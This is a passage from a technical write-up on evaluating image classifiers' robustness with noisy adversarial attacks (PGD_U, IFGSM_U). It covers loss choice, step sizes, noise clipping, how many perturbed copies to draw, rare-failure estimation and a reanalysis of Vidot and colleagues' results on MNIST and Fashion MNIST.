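$$\nabla_x\, \phi(m) = \phi'(m)\; y\, \nabla_x f(x).$$

The factor $\phi'(m)$ is a single negative number, so its size affects the length of the gradient but not its direction. Both kinds of step discard the length, one by taking signs and the other by dividing by it. Cross-entropy and the linear loss $\frac{1}{2}(1-m)$, which Vidot and colleagues use in training, therefore produce the same attack.

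This equivalence can fail in computer arithmetic. An ordinary two-class network can have a margin of 120. Cross-entropy then multiplies the gradient by about $e^{-120} \approx 10^{-52}$, which single precision rounds to zero, so the attack stops even though the network still has a useful gradient. The linear loss avoids this problem because its factor is always −½.

The decision trees of the final version can lose their gradient in another way. At each branching point $i$, a tree sends the image left with probability

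$$p_i(x) = \sigma(\langle v_i, M_i \odot x \rangle),$$

where $v_i$ is a list of learned weights, the mask $M_i$ keeps a random half of the pixels, and $\sigma(a) = 1/(1+e^{-a})$ squeezes the result between 0 and 1. The gradient of $p_i$ contains the factor $p_i(1-p_i)$. If the weighted sum is 20, $p_i$ rounds to 1 in single precision and the factor becomes exactly zero. If this happens at every branching point, IFGSM never leaves $x$, whatever the loss, while the random start of PGD may carry the image to a place where the gradient is usable.

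With three or more classes the choice of loss does affect the direction of the steps. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) is a common alternative to cross-entropy. It uses the logits $z_i$, the raw class scores before their conversion into probabilities:

$$L_{\mathrm{DLR}}(x,y) = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i \ne y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Here $\pi_1$ and $\pi_3$ are the classes with the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all logits by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so inflating a network's scores cannot mask its gradient.

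*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) compares the two losses in Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Each attack ran for 100 gradient steps with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255 against networks trained to resist attack. The table gives the results for one network design on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100. Lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

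| Loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 70.28% | 272 s | 44.06% | 213 s |
| DLR | 68.23% | 276 s | 39.59% | 216 s |
| Cross-entropy to initialise, then DLR | 67.67% | 276 s | 39.00% | 215 s |
| DLR to initialise, then cross-entropy | 69.55% | 274 s | 43.01% | 215 s |
| Targeted DLR, repeated for several wrong classes | 67.29% | 1,938 s | 38.81% | 1,241 s |

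On CIFAR-100, using cross-entropy alone would have overstated the network's accuracy under attack by about five percentage points, and the better loss would have taken almost no extra time. Someone who extends PGD_U to many classes should therefore start with cross-entropy and continue with DLR. DLR is undefined for the two-class tasks of Vidot and colleagues because there is no third-highest score, but the plain score difference works for them.

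### Step size and the random start

In the final version, the 20 steps have a total length of exactly $b$. IFGSM starts at $x$, so under an $\ell_\infty$ budget a pixel reaches the edge of the ball only if its gradient keeps the same sign for all 20 steps. If the sign is wrong for the first three steps, the pixel moves three steps one way and 17 the other, and ends $0.7b$ from its starting value. In the first version, the steps added up to 0.8, eight times the smaller budget, so a pixel could take several steps in the wrong direction and still reach the edge.

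PGD has less room still, because its random start can put a pixel on the wrong side of its original value. Suppose the start is uniform over the ball, as in the usual form of PGD, and the gradient always pushes a given pixel upwards. The pixel starts at an offset $u$ between $-b$ and $+b$, and the steps add $b$. If $u$ is positive, the pixel reaches the edge and the projection holds it there. If $u$ is negative, it stops at $u + b$, short of the edge. This happens to half of the pixels, which end on average at $b/2$, so the average over all pixels is

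$$\tfrac{1}{2} \cdot b + \tfrac{1}{2} \cdot \tfrac{b}{2} = 0.75\,b.$$

Against a linear classifier, PGD with these settings therefore does about three quarters of the possible damage, while IFGSM does all of it. For a total step length of $cb$, with $c$ between 1 and 2, the same calculation gives an average shortfall of $(2-c)^2 b/4$.

| Total length of the steps | Pixels that stop short | Average final offset |
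|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 50% | $0.75b$ |
| $1.25b$ | 37.5% | $0.86b$ |
| $1.5b$ | 25% | $0.94b$ |
| $2b$ | 0% | $b$ |

The shortfall can make PGD fail where IFGSM succeeds, as an example with a two-pixel image shows. Suppose both pixels are 0.5 and the classifier's score is $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.21$, where a positive score is correct. The original image scores 0.29. With $b = 0.1$, IFGSM lowers each pixel by 0.005 in each of the 20 steps and reaches (0.4, 0.4), where the score is −0.01, so the attack succeeds. If PGD stops short of 0.4 by $d_1$ in the first pixel and $d_2$ in the second, it succeeds only when $d_1 + 2d_2 < 0.01$. The probability of this is about 29%, so a tester who ran PGD once would most likely conclude that the image was safe.

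Under an $\ell_2$ budget the loss is about the same, but for a different reason. In 784 dimensions, a random point in an $\ell_2$ ball almost always lies close to the surface, in a direction almost at right angles to the gradient. Let $c$ now be the damage the attack has done to a linear classifier, as a share of the maximum possible, and let $t$ be the distance travelled, in units of $b$. Each step adds to $c$, but the projection removes part of the gain. For small steps, $dc/dt = 1 - c^2$, so $c = \tanh(t)$. The value of $c$ is therefore 0.76 after a distance of $b$ and 0.96 after $2b$.

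One remedy is to take twenty steps of $b/10$, which take no longer than twenty of $b/20$ and always reach the edge of the $\ell_\infty$ ball if the gradient keeps its sign. The larger steps make the end of the attack coarser, since a pixel whose best value lies inside the ball will jump back and forth across that value. Forty steps of $b/20$ avoid this but take twice as long.

All of this assumes a linear classifier, and real ones can behave differently. In one published $\ell_2$ test on distinguishing the digits 4 and 9, plain PGD made an undefended vote err on 63% of the images, while IFGSM did so on only 44%. The benefit of starting away from $x$ must have outweighed the shortfall in distance. Saturated trees or curvature of the score could be the cause. A tester can keep that benefit without losing distance by lengthening the steps.

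### Noise width and clipping

The noise half-width of 0.01 is a tenth of the $\ell_\infty$ budget and about 2.5 of the 255 grey levels of an ordinary image. Vidot and colleagues do not mention clipping after adding the noise, so some copies may lie outside the ball.

With the score changed to $x_1 + 2x_2 - 1.19$, the original two-pixel image scores 0.31. IFGSM again arrives at (0.4, 0.4), where the score is 0.4 + 0.8 − 1.19 = 0.01, so the attack fails. No attack could lower the score further, because both weights are positive and (0.4, 0.4) is the corner of the ball where both pixels are smallest. The image therefore contributes 0 to the worst-case risk.

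Now add noise $(\eta_1, \eta_2)$. The classifier errs if

$$0.01 + \eta_1 + 2\eta_2 < 0.$$

The noise is uniform over a square with sides of 0.02, and the points that satisfy this inequality fill a triangle with a quarter of the square's area. Each noisy copy therefore has a one in four chance of fooling the classifier. But the score is at least 0.01 when both pixels are at least 0.4, so all the copies that succeed lie outside the ball. With 100 copies, at least one success is practically certain. The image then adds 1 to the count used to compute the averaged-max risk, although no allowed perturbation can fool the classifier. Clipping the copies to the ball raises any pixel below 0.4 to 0.4, so the success rate drops to zero.

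However, clipping weakens the attack, because an attack tends to push pixels to the edge of the ball. Half of the noise at an edge pixel points outwards, and clipping cancels it. The other half moves the pixel inwards by 0.005 on average, so the clipped noise has an average inward shift of 0.0025. Against a linear classifier, this reduces the attack's effect by 2.5% on practically every copy. Unclipped noise has no such bias, and its changes to the pixels largely cancel. On an image of 784 pixels with equal weights, it shifts the score by only about 0.2% of the attack's effect.

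A tester who wants evenly distributed noise inside the ball can instead attack with a smaller budget of $b - s = 0.09$ and leave the noise unclipped, which still keeps every pixel within 0.1 of its original value. This weakens the attack, which loses 10% of its effect against a linear classifier. Running IFGSM_U on the two versions of the two-pixel image shows how the three treatments compare.

| Treatment of the noise | Copies that succeed with constant 1.19 (no allowed perturbation works) | Copies that succeed with constant 1.21 (the corner works) |
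|---|---|---|
| Unclipped | 25% | 75% |
| Clipped to the ball | 0% | 69% |
| Attack with budget 0.09, noise unclipped | 0% | 6% |

Clipping is usually the best choice for a security test, since it never counts a forbidden perturbation and keeps most of the attack's strength. However, 31% of the clipped copies in the last column fail although the attack itself succeeded, so the noiseless result should be tested too. The case for projecting the copies is even stronger with an $\ell_2$ budget, because shortening a noisy perturbation to length 1 typically reduces the attack's part of it by only about 1.3%, while guaranteeing that unprojected noise stays inside the ball would require cutting the attack's budget from 1 to 0.72.

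The copies also need clipping to the valid range of pixel values. Most pixels of an MNIST digit are exactly 0, and noise pushes about half of those still at 0 below the valid range. Clipping can't move a copy out of the ball, because the original image lies within the valid range and so clipping never moves a pixel further from its original value.

Much smaller noise would make the $n$ copies near-duplicates, while much larger noise would gradually undo the search. Noise that fills the whole budget leaves no attack at all, and Vidot and colleagues use this case as a naive defence, called UNIF, for comparison in training. The linear estimate suggests that 0.01 is already almost small enough to produce near-duplicates, but the published results don't always agree with this. On the digits 4 and 9 with the $\ell_2$ budget, noisy copies under IFGSM_U fooled the undefended vote 17% of the time,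 compared with 44% for IFGSM without noise. Whatever the cause, a tester can't assume that such small noise is harmless to an attack, and should report the success rate with and without it. It also helps to compute the figures with and without clipping when comparing new results with the published ones.

### Noise after one attack, or many random starts

A tester could also obtain $n$ perturbed copies by running PGD $n$ times from different random starts, but this takes far more compute. As a rule of thumb, the backward pass that produces a gradient takes about twice as long as a forward pass, so each attack step takes about as long as three forward passes.

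| Procedure (20 steps, 100 copies) | Gradient computations | Test runs of the classifier | Total, in forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD_U: one attack, 100 noises | 20 | 100 | 160 |
| PGD from 100 random starts | 2,000 | 100 | 6,100 |

The restarts take about 38 times as much computation. The computation used for the 100 noisy copies would be enough for only two complete PGD runs.

The restarts search more widely, since each can climb a different peak of the loss. Noise of 0.01 explores only the immediate surroundings of the point where a single run ended. Suppose one random start in ten leads to a peak where the classifier errs, and the rest lead to peaks where it is safely correct. Twenty restarts find the error with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$. PGD_U finds it with probability 0.1, and increasing $n$ doesn't help, since all the copies surround the same point.

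This also affects the averaged-max risk, which assumes independent draws. The copies made by PGD_U are independent only once the random start is fixed. If the tester treats the start as part of the distribution, a single perturbation in the example fools the classifier with probability 0.1, so at least one of 100 independent draws would almost certainly fool it. PGD_U, whose copies share one start, still finds the error only one time in ten. To match the definition, the tester can fix the start for each image in advance, for example by recording the random seed, and treat the noise around the resulting point as the whole distribution. IFGSM_U does not need this step against a classifier with fixed outputs, because its attack always ends at the same point.

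Noise is still better for measuring how precisely an attacker must hit the target. Restarts give only the share of starts that succeed, which depends on the attack as much as on the classifier.

The two methods can also be combined. Five random starts with 20 noisy copies each take 400 forward passes (5 × 60 + 100), 2.5 times as many as PGD_U with one start. In the example with one useful start in ten, they raise the probability of finding the error from 10% to 41%. The tester should keep the results for each start separate, because if the copies fail around four of the points and succeed around the fifth, the overall average shows only a 20% error rate and hides the weakness around the fifth point. IFGSM_U does not have this option against a fixed classifier, because every run from $x$ follows the same path.

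## How many perturbations to draw for each example

Vidot and colleagues drew 100 noisy copies per image, which is often more than needed to estimate the averaged risk but too few to catch a rare failure for the averaged-max risk. The averaged risk is a proportion, while the averaged-max risk depends on whether a search finds a failure, so the tester has to choose a risk before choosing the number of copies, $n$.

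### Finding at least one failure

Take one image and one attack result, and let $p$ be the probability that the classifier gets a noisy copy wrong (a "failure"). By the argument that put the three risks in order, the probability of at least one failure among $n$ independent copies is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

To make this at least 0.95, the tester needs $n \ge \ln 0.05 / \ln(1-p)$, which for small $p$ is roughly $3/p$.

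| Failure probability $p$ | Copies needed for a 95% chance of a failure | Chance with 50 copies | Chance with 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 29 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 0.05 | 59 | 92% | 99.4% |
| 0.01 | 299 | 39% | 63% |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 5% | 10% |

Testing 100 perturbed copies of each image detects nearly every image with a failure probability above 3%, but misses most images with a failure probability of 0.1%.

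For the averaged-max risk, the tester can stop drawing copies of an image at the first failure, because later copies cannot change the maximum. An image with $p = 0.1$ then takes ten copies on average instead of 100. Stopping early would inflate the averaged risk, because dividing the single failure by the number of copies drawn would give about 26% on average for that image, although its failure rate is 10%.

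### What a run without failures proves

If the classifier gets all $n$ copies right, its error probability $p$ may still be positive. The 95% upper confidence bound on $p$ solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives about 6% after 50 copies, 3% after 100 and 0.3% after 1,000.

*Certifying Neural Network Robustness to Random Input Noise from Samples* (2020) gives a more cautious formula, which requires at least $\frac{2}{q}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + 1\right)$ draws to show that $p$ is at most $q$ with confidence $1-\delta$. For a limit of 3% at 95% confidence, that is 267 draws without a failure, while the direct calculation needs only 99. The formula comes with a guarantee that at most 3% of further draws will have a smaller margin (the classifier's lead for the correct class) than the smallest one in the sample. But 99 independent draws are enough for that guarantee too. Recording margins is still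 worthwhile, because a smallest margin of 0.4 is more reassuring than one of 0.001, and an error count doesn't distinguish them.

The 95% confidence level applies to one image at a time. If 2,000 images all had a failure probability of 3%, about 95 of them would show no failure in 100 copies. A tester who wants the limit to hold for all 2,000 images can divide the permitted 5% error equally among them. The limit after 100 copies then rises from 3% to 10%, and bringing it back to 3% takes 348 copies per image.

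Even a very low limit on $p$ applies only to the noise around the point where the attack ended, so another random start might still find an adversarial example.

### Why $n$ belongs in the result

The averaged-max risk is a different quantity for each $n$. If every image had $p = 0.01$, the same classifier would have a risk of 39% with 50 copies and 63% with 100. Vidot and colleagues doubled $n$ between the two versions of their paper, so the averaged-max figures in the two versions would not be directly comparable even for the same classifiers.

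A tester who has kept the result for each copy can convert a measured risk to a smaller $n$. If one of an image's 100 copies failed, half of the possible selections of 50 copies include it, so the image counts as 0.5 towards the risk for $n = 50$. With two failures, it counts as about 0.75. Averaging these values over the images estimates the risk that a test with 50 copies would have measured. Converting to a larger $n$ is less reliable because it depends on failures the test has not found.

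The number of images with exactly one failure roughly indicates how many vulnerable images are still undetected. Suppose there are 40 such images among 2,000, with 100 copies of each. The single failure is equally likely to be on any of the 100 copies, so the last copy added about 40/100 = 0.4 images to the total on average. Each further copy will add fewer on average, because the images that fail most easily have already been found. Another 100 copies should therefore add at most about 40 images, or two percentage points. If only two images have a single failure, doubling $n$ is hardly worth the computation.

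### What random draws cannot reach

In high dimensions, extra draws are a very slow way to search for harmful perturbations. Take the linear model with which Goodfellow and colleagues explained FGSM, and give each of an MNIST image's 784 pixels the same weight $w$. The worst $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of size $b$ then shifts the score by $784\,bw$. Uniform noise between $-b$ and $+b$ has a standard deviation of $b/\sqrt{3}$ per pixel. Because the pixels are independent, their variances add up, and the score shifts with a standard deviation of

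$$\sqrt{784} \cdot \frac{bw}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 16.2\,bw.$$

The worst shift is therefore about 48 standard deviations. The best of 100 draws typically reaches 2.5 standard deviations, or 5% of the worst shift. The best of 10,000 reaches about 3.9 (8%), and the best of a million about 4.9 (10%). The chance that a single draw reaches even half the worst shift is below $10^{-127}$.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved a general version of this for perturbations measured in the $\ell_2$ norm. For an input with $d$ pixels, noise in a random direction has to be on the order of $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the smallest harmful perturbation to change the label, and for MNIST $\sqrt{d}$ is 28. The example has a further factor of $\sqrt{3}$ because uniform noise mostly stays well inside its limits. The result holds for linear classifiers and for others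 whose decision boundary is nearly flat, and their measurements on deep networks agreed closely with it.

They also analysed an attacker who can choose the most harmful direction within a random $k$-dimensional subspace. The factor then falls to $\sqrt{d/k}$. If $k$ is 1% of $d$, the attacker needs a perturbation ten times as long as the smallest harmful one, whatever the size of the image, so a small amount of directed search can replace a very large number of draws.

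PGD_U begins with a directed search, so its copies do not have to cover that distance, but the same arithmetic limits how much they can add. With a budget of 0.1 and noise of up to 0.01, the best of 100 unclipped copies increases the attack's effect on the linear classifier by about 0.5%, and the best of 10,000 by about 0.8%. One more gradient step of $b/20$ can add 5% if the attack has not yet reached the edge of the ball. A tester with spare computation should therefore use it for longer attacks or new random starts before going from 100 copies to 10,000.

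Random draws may still be enough to rank images by fragility. In *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020) searched for the largest radius around an image at which uniform noise fools the network at most about once in a thousand draws. Across images, the correlation between this radius and the size of the perturbation that PGD needed was 0.96 for one MNIST network and 0.69 for another. The noise radius is not a substitute for the distance to the nearest adversarial example, as Baluta and colleagues warn.

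### More copies or more images

The averaged risk raises a different problem, since its estimate can be wrong for two reasons: the tester has drawn only some of the possible noises and only some of the possible images. Let $e_i$ be the share of image $i$'s copies that fail. For a given image, this share has mean $p(x_i)$ and variance $p(x_i)(1-p(x_i))/n$, the usual variance of a proportion. The images also differ in $p$. The law of total variance adds the variation between images to the average variation within an image, and averaging over $m$ independent images divides the sum by $m$:

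$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{1}{m}\left[\mathrm{Var}(p(x)) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(x)(1-p(x))\,]}{n}\right].$$

Only the second term shrinks as $n$ grows. The table gives the standard error, the square root of this variance, in percentage points for $m = 2{,}000$ images and a mean risk of 0.1.

| How the failures are spread | $n = 1$ | $n = 10$ | $n = 100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image has $p = 0.1$ | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
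| A fifth of the images have $p = 0.5$, the others 0 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| A tenth of the images have $p = 1$, the others 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

In the last row, one copy of each image gives all the information, and the other 99 add nothing. In the middle row, the first ten copies add some information and the next 90 add almost none.

PGD_U is likely to produce results near the bottom of the table, because its copies all lie close together. In the linear example, $p$ lies between 1% and 99% only if the attack ends very close to the decision boundary, within about 0.5% of the attack's full effect. Failure rates under ordinary noise also vary widely between images. In Zhang and colleagues' PRBench results for uniform noise of up to 0.03, nearly 90% of the CIFAR-10 images that an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 classified correctly had a failure rate of at most 1%, while 5% had a rate above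 10%. Since the mean rate was 2.4%, that 5% of images must have produced nearly half of all failures.

Evaluations of language models have the same structure, with questions in place of images and repeated answers in place of noisy copies. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a case where the questions' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Compared with one answer per question, two answers cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds. *Position* (2025) recommends at least three random rephrasings per question, and then as many questions as the budget allows.

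For images, the cost of the attack changes the balance somewhat, since every new image needs its own. If an attack takes as long as $c$ forward passes, the variance for a fixed amount of computation is lowest at

$$n = \sqrt{c \cdot \frac{\mathbb{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}.$$

Twenty gradient steps take about as much computation as 60 forward passes, so the best $n$ for the middle row of the table is $\sqrt{60 \times 0.05/0.04} \approx 9$. The computation needed for 2,000 images with 100 copies each is enough for about 4,600 images with nine copies each, which would reduce the standard error from 0.45 to 0.31 points. For Miller's even spread, the best $n$ is 11.

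More images are not always available. The test sets of Vidot and colleagues contain only about 2,000 images each, and once a tester has used them all, only more copies of each image can reduce the remaining error. However, a larger $n$ does not make up for scarce images in their theory, because the guarantee for the averaged risk depends only on $m$.

The standard error needs care as well. With 2,000 images and 100 copies each, it is tempting to treat the results as 200,000 independent trials, which gives a standard error of 0.07 points in every row of the table. In the last row this is ten times too small. Miller's remedy is to compute one share per image and derive the standard error from the spread of those shares, which includes both sources of variation automatically:

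$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i=1}^{m} (e_i - \hat R)^2}.$$

Related images, such as successive frames of a video, are not independent either, so the standard error needs another correction. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for the shared passages raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

#### Comparing two classifiers

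Drawing more copies helps more when the tester is comparing the robustness of two classifiers. Both usually misclassify copies of the same images, so taking the difference image by image cancels much of the variation between images. Suppose a fifth of the images have $p = 0.5$ under one classifier and 0.4 under the other, and the rest have $p = 0$ under both. The true difference in averaged risk is two percentage points. With one copy of each of 2,000 images, the standard error of the measured difference is 0.71 points. With 100 copies it is 0.11, whereas the same increase in copies reduces the standard error of a single classifier's risk only from 0.67 to 0.45.

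Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found this pattern across many language-model evaluations. In comparisons on the same questions, the variation between repeated answers was typically larger than the variation between questions, so averaging over answers helped a great deal. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance without pairing or averaging, and by two to four with both. A language model's answers vary far more than a fixed image classifier's outputs do under noise of 0.01, so the gain for PGD_U may be smaller and needs to be measured.

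Wang also notes that the variation between questions doesn't matter to anyone interested only in the given set. A driving theory test with published questions is one example. Likewise, a tester who wants to know only how a classifier performs on these 2,000 images can drop $\mathrm{Var}(p(x))$ from the formula. More copies then always help, unless every $p(x)$ is 0 or 1.

### Failures too rare to count

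To estimate $p$ itself with a relative error of about 10%, plain sampling needs roughly $100/p$ draws: 10,000 for a failure rate of 1%, and 100 million for one in a million. Multi-level splitting, the staged method on Zhao's list, avoids most of this work. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, adapted it to neural networks. They use the score

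$$s(z) = \max_{i \ne y}\, (z_i - z_y),$$

where $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $y$ is the reference class, here the correct one. The network errs when $s$ reaches 0. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a population of $N$ random noises and compute $s$ for each noisy copy.
2. Set a level that the top tenth of the population reaches. The probability of reaching it is about 0.1.
3. Discard the rest and refill the population with duplicates of the survivors.
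4. Move each duplicate through $M$ small random steps. Reject any step that leaves the permitted noise range or takes $s$ below the level. (This is the Metropolis–Hastings method for uniform noise.) The duplicates spread out and become a nearly fresh sample of the noises above the level.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the next level would be 0 or higher. Then count the share of the population that makes the network err, and multiply it by the probabilities of all the earlier stages.

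If the population passes six levels and 30% of it then causes errors, the estimate is $0.1^6 \times 0.3 = 3 \times 10^{-7}$. If the network never errs, the levels rise without reaching 0 and the procedure never ends. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum and report an estimate of zero.

Each level takes about $N \times M$ forward passes, so the work grows with the number of levels. With $N = 10{,}000$ and $M = 1{,}000$, the six rounds of moves in the example take 60 million passes, compared with about 330 million for plain sampling. The advantage grows as failures become rarer. Estimating a probability of $10^{-12}$ takes about 120 million passes by splitting and $10^{14}$ by plain sampling.

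Webb and colleagues checked the method on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already identified the 172 of 500 safety properties that the network could violate. Splitting found a violation of all 172 and correctly returned zero for the other 328. Plain sampling missed eight of the rarest violations even with $10^{10}$ draws, and took about three minutes per property, compared with about three seconds for splitting. On images, the two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to count them. The number of moves mattered more on images. Using 250 per level gave acceptable accuracy on MNIST, but CIFAR-10, which has about four times as many input values, needed more.

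Someone using PGD_U can apply the same procedure to the noise around an attack result, such as an image whose 100 copies all passed. The procedure needs a score that varies smoothly with the input. When trees that output only −1 or +1 vote, the score changes in jumps, so many copies may tie at the same level. A stochastic classifier is harder still, because the same copy can score above a level on one run and below it on the next.

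Webb and colleagues add that someone facing an effective adversary may care more about the distance to the nearest failure, which their method does not measure.

### When to stop

A fixed $n$ wastes draws on easy images. In an example from Baluta and colleagues, the standard calculation requires over 55 million samples to decide whether a failure rate is above 0.1, with a tolerance of 0.001 and 99% confidence, whatever the true rate. If the true rate is 0.3, their program PROVERO needs 4,246. It starts with easier tests, such as whether the rate is far above or far below the threshold, and narrows the gap only if the results are inconclusive. The method in *PRoA* (2022) also adapts the number of draws, and both methods need many more when the true rate is close to the threshold.

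A tester cannot get the same saving by computing an ordinary confidence interval after each batch and stopping as soon as it looks good, because every check adds another chance of a false conclusion. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes the permitted error as a budget that an ordinary interval uses up all at once, leaving nothing for a second test if 100,000 samples turn out to be too few. Confidence sequences solve this with intervals that hold simultaneously after every draw. A simpler solution is to plan a few checks and divide the error budget among them.

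The rule below decides whether an image's failure probability is above or below 5%. It allows a 2.5% chance of error at the first look, 1.25% at the second and 0.625% at the third, which adds up to less than 5%.

| Copies drawn so far | Stop and report "below 5%" | Stop and report "above 5%" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 failures | 11 or more |
| 200 | 3 or fewer | 18 or more |
| 400 | 9 or fewer | 33 or more |

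An image whose failure count is between the limits goes on to the next row. If the count is still between the limits after 400 copies, the tester reports the image as undecided. Images that never fail or nearly always fail stop after 100 copies. The limits come from the binomial distribution. If the true failure rate were exactly 5%, a run of 100 copies would have no failures with probability 0.6% and 11 or more with probability 1.1%. The probability of at most one failure would be 3.7%, which is too high for the first check.

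*ProTIP* (Zhang et al., 2024) reports such a saving for text-to-image models. Its adaptive test reached the correct decision after 78 perturbed prompts, 122 fewer than a fixed sample of 200 that led to the same decision. A fixed sample of 100 would have done about as well, but a tester cannot know that number beforehand.

This rule suits the share of images above a tolerance. For the averaged-max risk, the tester should fix $n$ for all images and stop early only at a first failure. For the averaged risk, a pilot with about ten copies of each of a few hundred images is enough to choose $n$. With $n$ set to the pilot's number of copies per image, the average of $e_i(1-e_i)$, multiplied by $n/(n-1)$, estimates the variation within an image. Subtracting $1/n$ of that estimate from the variance of the $e_i$ gives an estimate of the variation between images. The tester then puts both estimates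 into the formula for the best $n$ and uses the result for every image in the main test.

These rules all work for a stochastic classifier too if it draws its randomness independently for each copy, a condition that Baluta and colleagues state for PROVERO. The probability $p$ then covers both the classifier's randomness and the noise, and $n$ is still chosen separately from $K$, the number of model draws averaged in each gradient step.

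## What the original experiments found and what they guarantee

Vidot and colleagues found that training on noisy attacked images made their voting classifiers far harder to fool. On the digits 1 and 7, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, PGD_U gave an averaged risk of 26.3% against an undefended classifier and 2.1% against one trained with PGD_U. However, the added noise often undoes the attack, and the accompanying guarantees cover a more limited attacker than a reader might assume.

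### Six tasks with decision trees

The final version of the paper has six two-class tasks. Three use pairs of similar MNIST digits, and three use pairs from Fashion MNIST, which has clothing pictures in the same format. Each task has about 2,000 test images, with 100 noisy copies of each. Vidot and colleagues trained some votes without a defence, some on images with uniform noise (UNIF), and some on images attacked with PGD_U or IFGSM_U.

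The table gives the results for an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.1 and sign voters, which output only −1 or +1. In each cell, the first figure is for the undefended vote and the second is for the vote trained with PGD_U. The last column is the theoretical upper limit on the averaged risk. A limit above 100% is uninformative.

| Task | Error without attack | Error under plain PGD | Averaged risk under PGD_U | Guaranteed limit |
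|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 7 | 0.5% → 0.6% | 45.4% → 1.8% | 37.5% → 1.3% | 77.0% → 4.6% |
| 4 and 9 | 1.5% → 3.9% | 92.9% → 10.8% | 65.1% → 9.0% | 136.7% → 20.0% |
| 5 and 6 | 1.5% → 1.5% | 50.0% → 5.5% | 38.7% → 3.7% | 92.3% → 13.1% |
| Sandal and ankle boot | 2.1% → 4.1% | 95.1% → 9.8% | 60.6% → 8.9% | 127.5% → 20.7% |
| Top and pullover | 3.8% → 4.8% | 59.6% → 10.2% | 47.7% → 8.9% | 84.4% → 20.5% |
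| Coat and shirt | 12.2% → 16.3% | 88.4% → 39.4% | 78.1% → 35.9% | 157.9% → 76.4% |

Training with PGD_U reduced the averaged risk by a factor of almost 30 on the digits 1 and 7, but only by a factor of about two on coats and shirts, where it also raised the error on unattacked images by four percentage points. Training on uniform noise was less effective, leaving the averaged risk on 1 and 7 at 36.9%. On sandals and boots, it raised the averaged risk from 60.6% to 71.4% and the error on unattacked images from 2.1% to 7.6%.

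Ordinary adversarial training, which uses plain PGD and offers no guarantee, also works well on these tasks. With the $\ell_2$ budget, it reduced the error under PGD from 32.6% to 2.7% on 1 and 7, and from 69.2% to 13.6% on 4 and 9. The main reason to prefer the new method is therefore its guarantee.

Neither attack was always stronger, so a tester who runs only one may pick the weaker one. Under the $\ell_\infty$ budget, plain IFGSM fooled the undefended votes on more images than PGD did in five of the six tasks, by as much as 13 percentage points on tops and pullovers. Under the $\ell_2$ budget, PGD fooled them on 29.2% of the images in that same task, and IFGSM on 19.4%.

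### Noise often undoes the attack

Vidot and colleagues trained one vote to minimise the guarantee for the averaged risk and another to minimise the guarantee for the averaged-max risk. The two risks in their tables therefore belong to different votes, and part of the gap between them may come from training. They also ran the plain attacks against both votes, so the plain and noisy attacks can be compared on the same vote. The next table shows the results for undefended sign voters under IFGSM. IFGSM has no random start, so the noisy copies should surround the point that the plain attack reached. The last column subtracts the averaged-max risk from the error under plain IFGSM. This difference is the smallest possible share of images on which the plain attack succeeded and none of the 100 noisy copies did.

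| Task and budget | First vote: IFGSM | First vote: averaged risk | Second vote: IFGSM | Second vote: averaged-max risk | Attack succeeds, no copy does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 9, $\ell_2$ | 44.7% | 15.7% | 46.1% | 33.7% | at least 12.4% |
| 1 and 7, $\ell_\infty$ | 42.8% | 35.0% | 47.4% | 44.8% | at least 2.6% |
| 4 and 9, $\ell_\infty$ | 93.5% | 60.1% | 92.6% | 80.0% | at least 12.6% |
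| 5 and 6, $\ell_\infty$ | 51.9% | 39.5% | 51.4% | 48.1% | at least 3.3% |
| Sandal and boot, $\ell_\infty$ | 95.7% | 58.8% | 95.0% | 73.4% | at least 21.6% |
| Top and pullover, $\ell_\infty$ | 72.3% | 57.3% | 71.6% | 67.8% | at least 3.8% |
| Coat and shirt, $\ell_\infty$ | 90.1% | 75.6% | 90.1% | 86.5% | at least 3.6% |

In the first row, the noise reduced the success rate from 44.7% to 15.7%. A hundred tries per image raised it to 33.7%, still well below the 46.1% that the attack achieved on the second vote without noise. Separate training explains little of the difference between 15.7% and 33.7%, because the plain attack does only 1.4 points better on the second vote. So in this experiment, the extra tries mainly recovered part of the success rate lost to the noise.

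Such small noise barely changes the score of a linear classifier, so the votes of trees must have a much more jagged score near the attacked images. The attack ends in a small pocket of errors, and slight noise moves the image out of it. Training with PGD_U seems to remove most of these pockets. For the vote trained with PGD_U on 4 and 9 with the $\ell_\infty$ budget, IFGSM succeeded on 12.1% of the images without noise and 10.1% with it.

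The averaged risk therefore understates weakness most for an undefended vote. Comparing defences by averaged risk alone could favour a classifier that is merely jagged over one that resists the attack.

### An average above the "worst case"

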